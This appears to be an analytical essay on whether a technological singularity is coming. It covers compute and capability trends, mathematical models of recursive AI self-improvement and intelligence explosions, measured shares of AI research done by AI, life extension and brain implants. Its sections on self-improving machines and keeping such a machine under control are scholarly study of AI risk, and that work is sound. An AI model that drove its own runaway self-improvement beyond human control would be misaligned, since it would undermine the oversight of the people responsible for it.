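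Measures of capability show no slowdown since then. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose from 150 to 167 between August 2025 and September 2026, about as fast as in the year before.

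This doesn't quite refute Jin and colleagues, because they counted systems and papers. Companies could release fewer notable models while making larger improvements with each one. In that case, the forecast could come true without bearing on the singularity.

### What each doubling costs

The number of transistors on a chip has kept rising. Phil Harper's blog post *Change that's too fast for humans* lists 2,300 for Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, 16 billion for Apple's M1 in 2020 and 92.2 billion for Nvidia's GeForce 5090 in 2025. On these figures, the count doubled about every 2.1 years. Modis expected it to rise at most eightfold from its level in about 2012. A leading Intel processor had 3.1 billion transistors then, and Nvidia's chip has about 30 times as many.

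Much of the recent increase comes from larger chips, though. Nvidia's chip covers about 750 square millimetres and Apple's about 120, so the newer chip has slightly fewer transistors per square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes both, advertises the process it brought into mass production in late 2025 as about 15 per cent denser than the previous generation. Doubling the density would take five such steps.

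The price of computation has also kept falling, but without the acceleration that Kurzweil's model requires. The GeForce 5090 went on sale for about $2,000, a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. By Nvidia's figures, it performs about 10¹⁴ standard calculations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁵ of the very rough kind that AI systems can use. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025. Measured from his figure for 2000, computation per dollar has doubled every 1.2 to 1.6 years, depending on which kind of calculation we count. At those rates, $1,000 will buy the computing power of one brain between about 2028 and 2038, and the amount he expected in 2045 between about 2070 and 2090. Better software can make up for some of the delay, since AI systems now need less computation for a given task.

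Sustaining even steady exponential growth has required far more research effort over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

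In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate is proportional to the resources invested, so 18 times the effort should have produced about 18 times the growth rate, but the rate stayed roughly the same. The comparison isn't exact, because Bloom and colleagues measured research and Kurzweil's N is spending on computing, but both have risen enormously. Better tools do speed up further progress, but nearly all of that gain seems to have gone into offsetting the growing difficulty of the problems.

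AI research may follow the same pattern. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress costs more than the last. Such a trend can last as long as budgets keep growing, so it depends on investors as well as engineers.

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 important events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. By this measure, innovation per person peaked in 1873, and on his curve it would fall back to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. The futurist John Smart replied that much innovation now happens inside machines and complex systems, where a historian is unlikely to notice it.

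Smart's reply is reasonable but hard to test. A simpler problem is that Huebner divides by population. The population rose more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so if the number of important events each year had stayed the same, innovation per head would have fallen by almost four-fifths. Huebner's ratio is a crude version of Bloom and colleagues' research productivity, and it can fall while total progress stays steady or even speeds up. Modis, who also believes that change follows an S-curve, thinks the baby-boom generation will have seen more change than any other, which puts the peak more than a century after Huebner's. Lists of events seem no more reliable for dating a peak than for dating a singularity.

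### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

Even if computing keeps improving exponentially, most of what people buy is not computing. The Australian economist John Quiggin asked in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) what would happen if computation became a thousand times cheaper in twenty years. He developed the argument a week later in *Singularity draft review* (2005) and reissued it as *The Singularity has been postponed* in October 2026.

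Quiggin describes two possibilities. Computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, and so gradually stop contributing to growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each industry would then start to improve as fast as computing does. This happened in communications, where he puts technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades and at 70 per cent a year from about 1990. He writes that a few years of such growth across the whole economy would "make most current economic calculations irrelevant".

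As the price of computation falls, computing's share of the economy depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when the price drops. If the elasticity is exactly 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and total spending doesn't change. After a thousandfold fall in price, spending would be four times as large with an elasticity of 1.2, but only a quarter as large with 0.8. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because computing's share stays stable only if the elasticity is very close to 1.

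He suggests that the value might stay near 1 because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the computation needed, so exponentially cheaper computers bring only steady improvement. The same reasoning applies to Kurzweil's dates, because a thousand times more computation need not mean a thousand times more useful intelligence.

There is some evidence that progress outside computing has slowed. *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (deBoer, 2026) notes that American infant mortality fell from about 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 1900 to about 20 in 1970, but by only two per 1,000 in the past thirty years. The slowdown partly reflects earlier success, since a rate below 6 can't fall by another 80. But the main gains came from sanitation and antibiotics, and cheap computing has not produced a comparable improvement in infant survival.

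Quiggin thought computing was unlikely to transform the economy, but he would not rule it out, and said that even a small chance was worth planning for. He applies the argument to AI in a further repost, again titled *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). If superintelligent agents arrive, he writes, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise it will transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He currently finds the second outcome a bit more plausible.

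Investment alone can't show whether the trend will continue or level off. According to Tom's Hardware, the four largest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in the previous year. The companies are betting on high elasticity, and the investment will pay off only if customers eventually spend enough on AI to cover it.

Quiggin's objection works well against the claim that cheaper chips will transform the economy, since decades of falling chip prices have not transformed housing, transport or much of medicine. Like the bottleneck argument about economic growth, it is weaker if machines acquire all human abilities, as Kurzweil expects. Demand for computation would then include demand for nursing and building, so its past elasticity would be a poor guide.

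## Can machines that improve their successors cause runaway growth?

An autopilot regulates itself to hold an aircraft on course, but it does not design autopilots. If it could design a replacement that was a better designer than itself, it would be self-improving as well as self-regulating. Whether repeating this process would cause runaway growth depends on how much each machine improves on the last and how long each improvement takes.

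### From Good to Chalmers

Good's argument starts from a machine better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. People would have designed the first such machine, so the machine, as a better designer, should be able to improve on their work. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that the newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?* quotes.

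"Unquestionably" is too strong. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, so it supports an endless series of improvements, but it doesn't show how large they would be. If the second machine is 10 per cent more capable than the first, and each later gain is half the one before, the series can go on for ever without any machine becoming more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

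Vinge added in 1993 that each machine would arrive sooner than the last, as well as being better. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, he wrote, because they can imagine the results of an action before they try it. He expected superhuman intelligence to bring a similar leap in speed, and saw no reason why it should not create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

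The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
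3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument is qualified with "absent defeaters", meaning that wars, disasters, deliberate bans or a lack of interest could prevent the predicted outcome. The argument also allows a generous amount of time, with centuries for the first premise and decades for the later steps.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution, an unthinking process, produced human intelligence, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it too. The second premise requires a method that people can keep improving until it produces superhuman intelligence. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method in this way. Chalmers thought that people could improve programming and machine learning enough to do so.

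The third premise depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 48th successor is nearly 100 times as intelligent as the first machine, assuming that intelligence can be meaningfully measured this way. The thesis rules out the shrinking gains in the example above, so most of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

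### The mathematics of a self-improvement loop

Many models describe the loop with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is its rate of growth, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles its rate of growth, so growth is exponential. If r is one half, capability grows only as the square of time. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with a singularity at a finite date.

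If r is only slightly above 1, the singularity can still be far away. If capability starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, the singularity comes after 10/(r − 1) years, which is 10 years for an r of 2, 100 years for 1.1 and 1,000 years for 1.01.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes an r of 2. The machines' ability starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months while people design them. After about ten years they match humans and take over the design work, and their ability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the starting gap moves that date by only about five years. The date depends much more on r. If growth were just as fast at the handover but r were 1.1, the last stage would take 22 years. Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a rough measure of intelligence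 and presents his dates only as an illustration.

Economists try to derive r from the way research works. Their starting point is a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 1, doubling L doubles the pace of progress, but if λ is 0.7, it raises the pace by only 62 per cent. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate that a fixed team can achieve by about 29 per cent.

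A human team of constant size therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. But once AI systems can do the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more researchers. If C is the available computing power, L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is r in the simpler equation. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, because the gain from the extra researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of the work.

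The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this model describes a "labour explosion", in which the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence, but nobody has a good model of that.

### When the cycles can't get any shorter

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case of runaway growth in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, approaches four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

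Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers have to build and test each new machine. The first four doublings happen on the same dates as before. The table shows what happens next.

| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Year, with no minimum | Year, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
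| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.999996 | 7.75 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 4 | never |

With the minimum in place, the singularity disappears. Growth becomes exponential again after year 3.75, but at 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold before the machines took over. By year 10 the computers are more than 500 million times as fast as at the start.

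Ord builds his paper on this distinction. He calls the time one pass around the loop takes the generation time, and he argues that most models of self-improvement are wrong to leave it out. An equation such as dA/dt = kA^r assumes that each tiny improvement feeds back at once, but real feedback comes in steps. Ord points out that even a howling loudspeaker gets louder in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone, which takes about a tenth of a second if the microphone is 30 metres away. Steps that short hardly matter, but a cycle of AI development can take months or years.

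For example, with r = 2 and k = 1, a system with a starting capability of 1 reaches infinity after one year under the continuous equation. If the same rule applies only once a year, so that each year's gain equals the square of the current capability, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite in every year, as it does in any model that advances by a fixed time step.

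Ord's singularity theorem says exactly when a process that advances in steps has a singularity. Two conditions must hold.

1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited period.
2. The improvements must add up to an infinite total, so that capability passes every level.

Neither condition can make up for the failure of the other. If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large each improvement is. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times shrink only slightly faster, but they add up to about 100 years. Even improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are then enough for a singularity.

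Growth can be steep because each generation improves a lot or because generations are short, and the theorem shows that a singularity depends almost entirely on how short the generations become. This supports the part of the argument that Vinge added to Good's. It also explains why Ord expects growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. In the usual equation, any curve that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Replacing the power of A with other functions allows a narrow class of exceptions, including Kurzweil's double exponential. With a fixed minimum generation time, no curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Training a large model, manufacturing chips and running an experiment all take some irreducible amount of time, so some minimum is very likely.

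He describes one way an explosion could unfold. AI systems take over more of the research, the cycles shorten, and the growth rate climbs. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth settles into a fast exponential, then levels off as capability nears some ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a related model that combines the delay around the loop, the share of each potential gain that survives development, and the rate at which further progress gets harder.

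Ord's theorem convincingly rules out infinite capability, but he doubts that anyone working in the field expects that, so most of the practical question remains open. A minimum generation time also doesn't limit how large each improvement is. Ord himself writes that even if self-improvement only sped up research tenfold, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

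The philosopher David Thorstad argues against runaway growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and he thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

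Chalmers, for instance, supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad considers this far too little to support a claim about many generations of machines, and he seems right. Turing also worked when nobody had yet designed a general-purpose computer, and an equally gifted person today would probably make a smaller difference to the field.

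Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find, citing Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study AI progress, replied to this kind of argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They accept that research gets harder, but point out that the research workforce also grows once AI systems can do the work. The outcome therefore depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

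Chip density doubled about 20 times while the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more work than the one before. With this increase added to Solomonoff's example, the first three doublings take 2, 1.2 and 0.7 years, and the singularity moves only from year 4 to about year 4.7. The work would have to double with every step to stop the acceleration. Diminishing returns on this scale are therefore a weak objection to a loop in which researchers really do become twice as fast each time.

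But faster thinking alone doesn't double the density of chips. Manufacturers also need factories, machines and money, so Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to software. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI systems learn to improve the other process.

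Davidson and three economists showed in 2026 that, in a model, automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough through research on both software and hardware. Nobody knows which tasks will take longest to automate.

Computing power could be an even tighter bottleneck, since researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If useful experiments get bigger as models do, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power. But better researchers might learn more from small experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who both contributed to Cunningham's paper, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, but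 their results were inconclusive.

Thorstad adds that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. This objection depends partly on the choice of scale because, as Ord notes, Elo is logarithmic. Each gain of 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress when measured in odds. Ord proves that switching between two such scales can't create or remove a singularity. The choice of scale does affect whether a machine counts as "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than a person, and researchers have no agreed scale for that.

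The scale can also make a finite improvement look infinite. An AI system's average time between mistakes can become infinite when it stops making any, even though its reliability has only reached 100 per cent. Ord warns that METR's measure of task length has a similar weakness. An infinite value would mean perfect performance on the kind of task being measured, but the system could still be bad at other kinds.

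Some defenders of an intelligence explosion now make a more modest claim than the one Thorstad attacks. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They could be right about three years of progress in one even if Thorstad is right that machines won't improve themselves to many times human intelligence.

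### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed figures on AI's part in AI research, all of them self-reported. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) repeats two of them. AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the second figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

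A 26 per cent share doesn't imply a large acceleration. If that work had taken up 26 per cent of the researchers' time, and Claude now did it instantly with everything else unchanged, the whole process would be about 35 per cent faster. Doubling the speed would require cutting the total time in half. Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead, so the real effect could be larger, but Anthropic says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is also self-reported, though a company trying to exaggerate its products would have little reason to invent it.

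AI systems have improved at judging research as well as at writing code. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, the company's Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

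### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Machines can do a large share of the work of improving their successors without creating a strong feedback loop. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, which occurs when the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

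1. The return to research, which is the percentage gain in software efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort over the long run. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
2. The gain in capability from more efficient software. Measured on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, this is about 6.5.
3. The extra research effort that results from each additional point on that index.

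The third quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Self-sustaining acceleration begins when a model one point better than the last makes research about 15 per cent more productive. A one-point gain is a fairly ordinary upgrade, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

To estimate the gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, well short of 15 per cent.

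The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers, also based on their impressions, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Programmers can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of research by the same amount.

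However, the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, so it may understate the recent effect. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the effect would be about 19 per cent a point, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing.

The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. With those values instead of 1, the threshold would be between about 8 and 13 per cent, a range that includes 9 per cent. These figures suggest that AI research had probably not reached self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026, but that nobody could measure how far away it was.

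Ord argues more generally that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole course. Growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent a month would look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, the curve would have no singularity. This makes Thorstad's complaint about weak evidence partly unanswerable, though the difficulty is no greater for those who expect an explosion than for those who deny one.

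### What would follow full automation?

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper has unusually prominent authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Davidson, and Eth. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, which doesn't require a singularity. They consider such an explosion possible but uncertain.

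Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's.

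They then use Jones's model, with averages from Ho and Whitfill of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling in the model takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as today.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because Ord's version of the model doesn't allow values above 1. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, even though λ is meant to represent duplicated effort. The ratio of λ to β matters more than either value alone, since the historical record mainly shows how fast progress and research effort grew relative to each other. If we keep the ratio but set λ to 1, β becomes 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the conclusion still holds as long as the ratio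 is right.

That is far from certain. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible ratios includes values well below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues explain that the estimates may be too high because computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, and some software improvements work well only on very large computers. If computing power stopped growing, further such improvements might bring little benefit. The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

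The time needed to train each generation is a further difficulty. Once progress is ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If each generation needed such a run, it would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. Three months is not a firm minimum, because developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training takes less time. But the calculation assumes no other obstacles, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how much these shortcuts can help.

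Data could also be a limit. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that progress is more likely to accelerate in the near future in narrow, easily checked skills than in abilities useful across the economy. The narrow skills are enough to keep the loop going, so it could transform AI research for some time before it had much effect on hospitals or farms.

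Claims became bolder in November 2026, though the two here are warnings and forecasts, not measurements. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

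AI companies hold much of the evidence that could test such claims. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how the companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on spending for the last of these, only a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

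## Would autonomous technology make humanity post-human?

Machines could take over all AI research and still leave people with the same bodies and the same power to switch the machines off. A post-human era would also require technology to alter human biology, merge with human brains, or take over the decisions that people now make. Even if technology is becoming autonomous, it doesn't follow that it will do any of these.

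### Altered biology

Grinin and Grinin (2019), in *Technological Dimension of Big History and the Cybernetic Revolution*, expect the change to come through medicine. They forecast that doctors will correct defective genes, that parents will choose some of a child's features before birth, and that life expectancy will rise by 15 years or more in the 2050s. Their theory explains why an ageing society would want such treatments, but it needs further assumptions to predict a post-human society.

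1. Treatments will slow ageing or redesign traits, as well as repairing damage.
2. They will be safe and cheap enough for most people to have them.
3. The resulting people will differ enough from healthy humans today to need a different name.

Gene editing has so far mostly been used to treat disease. In November 2023, British regulators approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors take blood stem cells from a patient with sickle-cell disease and edit them to make a kind of haemoglobin that the body normally stops producing after birth. They then clear the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor that researchers had built in about six months to correct a mutation in his liver cells. Grinin and Grinin had guessed that gene therapy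 would succeed first in sports medicine, because of the money there, but its first successes have been in treating serious disease.

Neither treatment changes the DNA that a patient passes on to children. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first babies with edited genomes in 2018, and a court later sent him to prison. Designing a child's traits is much harder than correcting a single fault. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Loïc Yengo and colleagues, 2022) linked about 12,000 variants to height alone. Heritable changes would also spread slowly. Even if every child born from 2040 onwards had an edited genome, only about a quarter of the world's population would have one in 2060.

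Longer lives could come sooner, since a drug can work on people who are already alive, but recent trends are discouraging. The gerontologist Jay Olshansky and his co-authors examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Their paper, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), found that gains in life expectancy had slowed, and that only South Korea and Hong Kong had had a period of very rapid improvement. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a German summary of the paper. The Harvard biologist William Mair adds, in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper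 limits—for now* (2024), that average lifespan rose over this period but maximum lifespan did not.

Olshansky has a good record of forecasting life expectancy. He told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues predicted in 1990 that its rise would slow early in the 21st century.

Further gains in life expectancy are hard because, as a rule of thumb, an adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Halving the death rate at every age therefore adds only about eight years to the average life, and adding 15 years means cutting death rates by nearly three-quarters. Curing one disease would not be enough, because people who escaped it would soon die of another. Curing every cancer would add only about three years.

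Grinin and Grinin don't make clear how quickly they expect life expectancy to rise by 15 years. If they mean within the 2050s, it would have to rise by a year and a half every year. They probably mean compared with 2019, which would require about five months a year. The historical pace in the leading countries is about three months a year. At that pace, the life expectancy of Japanese women could rise from 85 to 100 in six decades, "but not 500", the demographer James Vaupel said in *In Methuselah's Mould* (2004).

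Critics of Olshansky reply that past trends reflect medicine that never tried to slow ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that treating the symptoms of old age was bound to bring marginal gains, and that an industry working on the causes should do much better. Animal studies offer some support. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets, altered genes and the drug rapamycin all lengthen animals' maximum lifespan. In mice, rapamycin extends life by about 10 to 25 per cent. The same percentage in people would mean roughly 8 to 20 more years, enough to make the Grinins' forecast look sensible, but a treatment that helps a short-lived mouse may do much less for a species that already lives for eighty years.

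The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for treatments that markedly slow biological ageing. *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience* (2021), which studies how recovery from stress worsens with age, also concludes that curing particular diseases won't greatly extend the maximum lifespan, but it finds no law of nature against intervening in ageing itself. They still disagree about whether researchers will manage to do so in people before 2100, and past death rates can't settle that question. Since even Fight Aging! concedes that no such therapy has reached patients on a large scale, I think Olshansky's expectation is the better default for now, though one successful human trial would be a good reason to revise it.

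Kurzweil is far more optimistic. He expects that by the early 2030s medicine will give people back at least a year of life for every year that passes. The popular name for this threshold, "escape velocity", comes from de Grey's *Escape Velocity* (2004). The idea is that early treatments needn't be very good, because if they give a 60-year-old another twenty years, researchers can use that time to invent better ones.

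*Ethics of a long life* (2024) puts the gain in the best-performing countries since 1850 at about three months a year, so Kurzweil needs four times the historical pace. This comparison understates the gap, because much of the past gain came from better hygiene, better food and control of infections that killed children, which doesn't help someone who is already 70. By the rule of thumb above, a person's risk of dying stays constant only if the death rate at every age falls by about 8 per cent every year, whereas a gain of three months a year corresponds to a fall of about 2 per cent.

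Success on this scale would also not settle whether anyone had become post-human. People who lived to 97 would be like today's healthiest old people, but there would be more of them. A pill that slowed ageing might not involve any autonomous technology.

### Merger with machines

Kurzweil thinks that robots small enough to travel in the blood will repair the body and connect the brain to the cloud. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, he expects brain interfaces to contribute to people's decisions in the 2030s, and robots that enter the brain through its capillaries to help multiply intelligence a million times by 2045. Such devices would have to reach far more of the brain than any existing implant does, and carry information in as well as out. They would also have to be safe enough for healthy people to want them, and the brain would have to be able to use the information they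 sent it.

Fewer than 200 people worldwide have an implanted brain-computer interface, a device that turns neural activity into commands for a machine, according to a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic (Peel, Bott and Cookson, 2026). About 120 patients in China have had a device in place for more than a month, according to a report in November by the Chinese trade site Keji Qujiao (2026). Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, had 21 participants in January.

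The number of people counted as having had a brain-computer interface implanted depends on the criteria used. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 participants in long-term trials up to 2023 and another, with looser criteria, that found 214 patients. One of the users Peel and colleagues interviewed had his implant for only a few days, around an operation for brain tumours. If there are 200 users now and the number doubles every year, about 100 million people will have an implant in 2045, a little over 1 per cent of the world's population.

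Brain-computer interfaces have improved much faster than their number of users has grown. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that works out which keys a paralysed person is trying to press. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own statements, reports typing by a similar method. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) describes a device that decodes attempted speech.

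| Method | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Attempted typing, one participant | 22 |
| Neuralink, fingers matched to letters | up to 40 |
| Attempted speech at home, one participant | 56 on average |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 |

Casey Harrell, who uses the speech device, has motor neurone disease, and other people find his own speech very hard to understand. Over nearly two years he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words. He judged 92 per cent of the sentences to be correct or mostly correct. He emails, keeps a job and talks to his daughter without researchers there to help.

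This is a remarkable recovery of an ability he had lost, but he is still slower than a person who can speak. Implants that move a cursor are also still catching up with the mouse. By Neuralink's figures, an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits a second on average, and several of its participants have reached that range, with one passing 10. A merger with the cloud would require implants to be far faster than a mouse.

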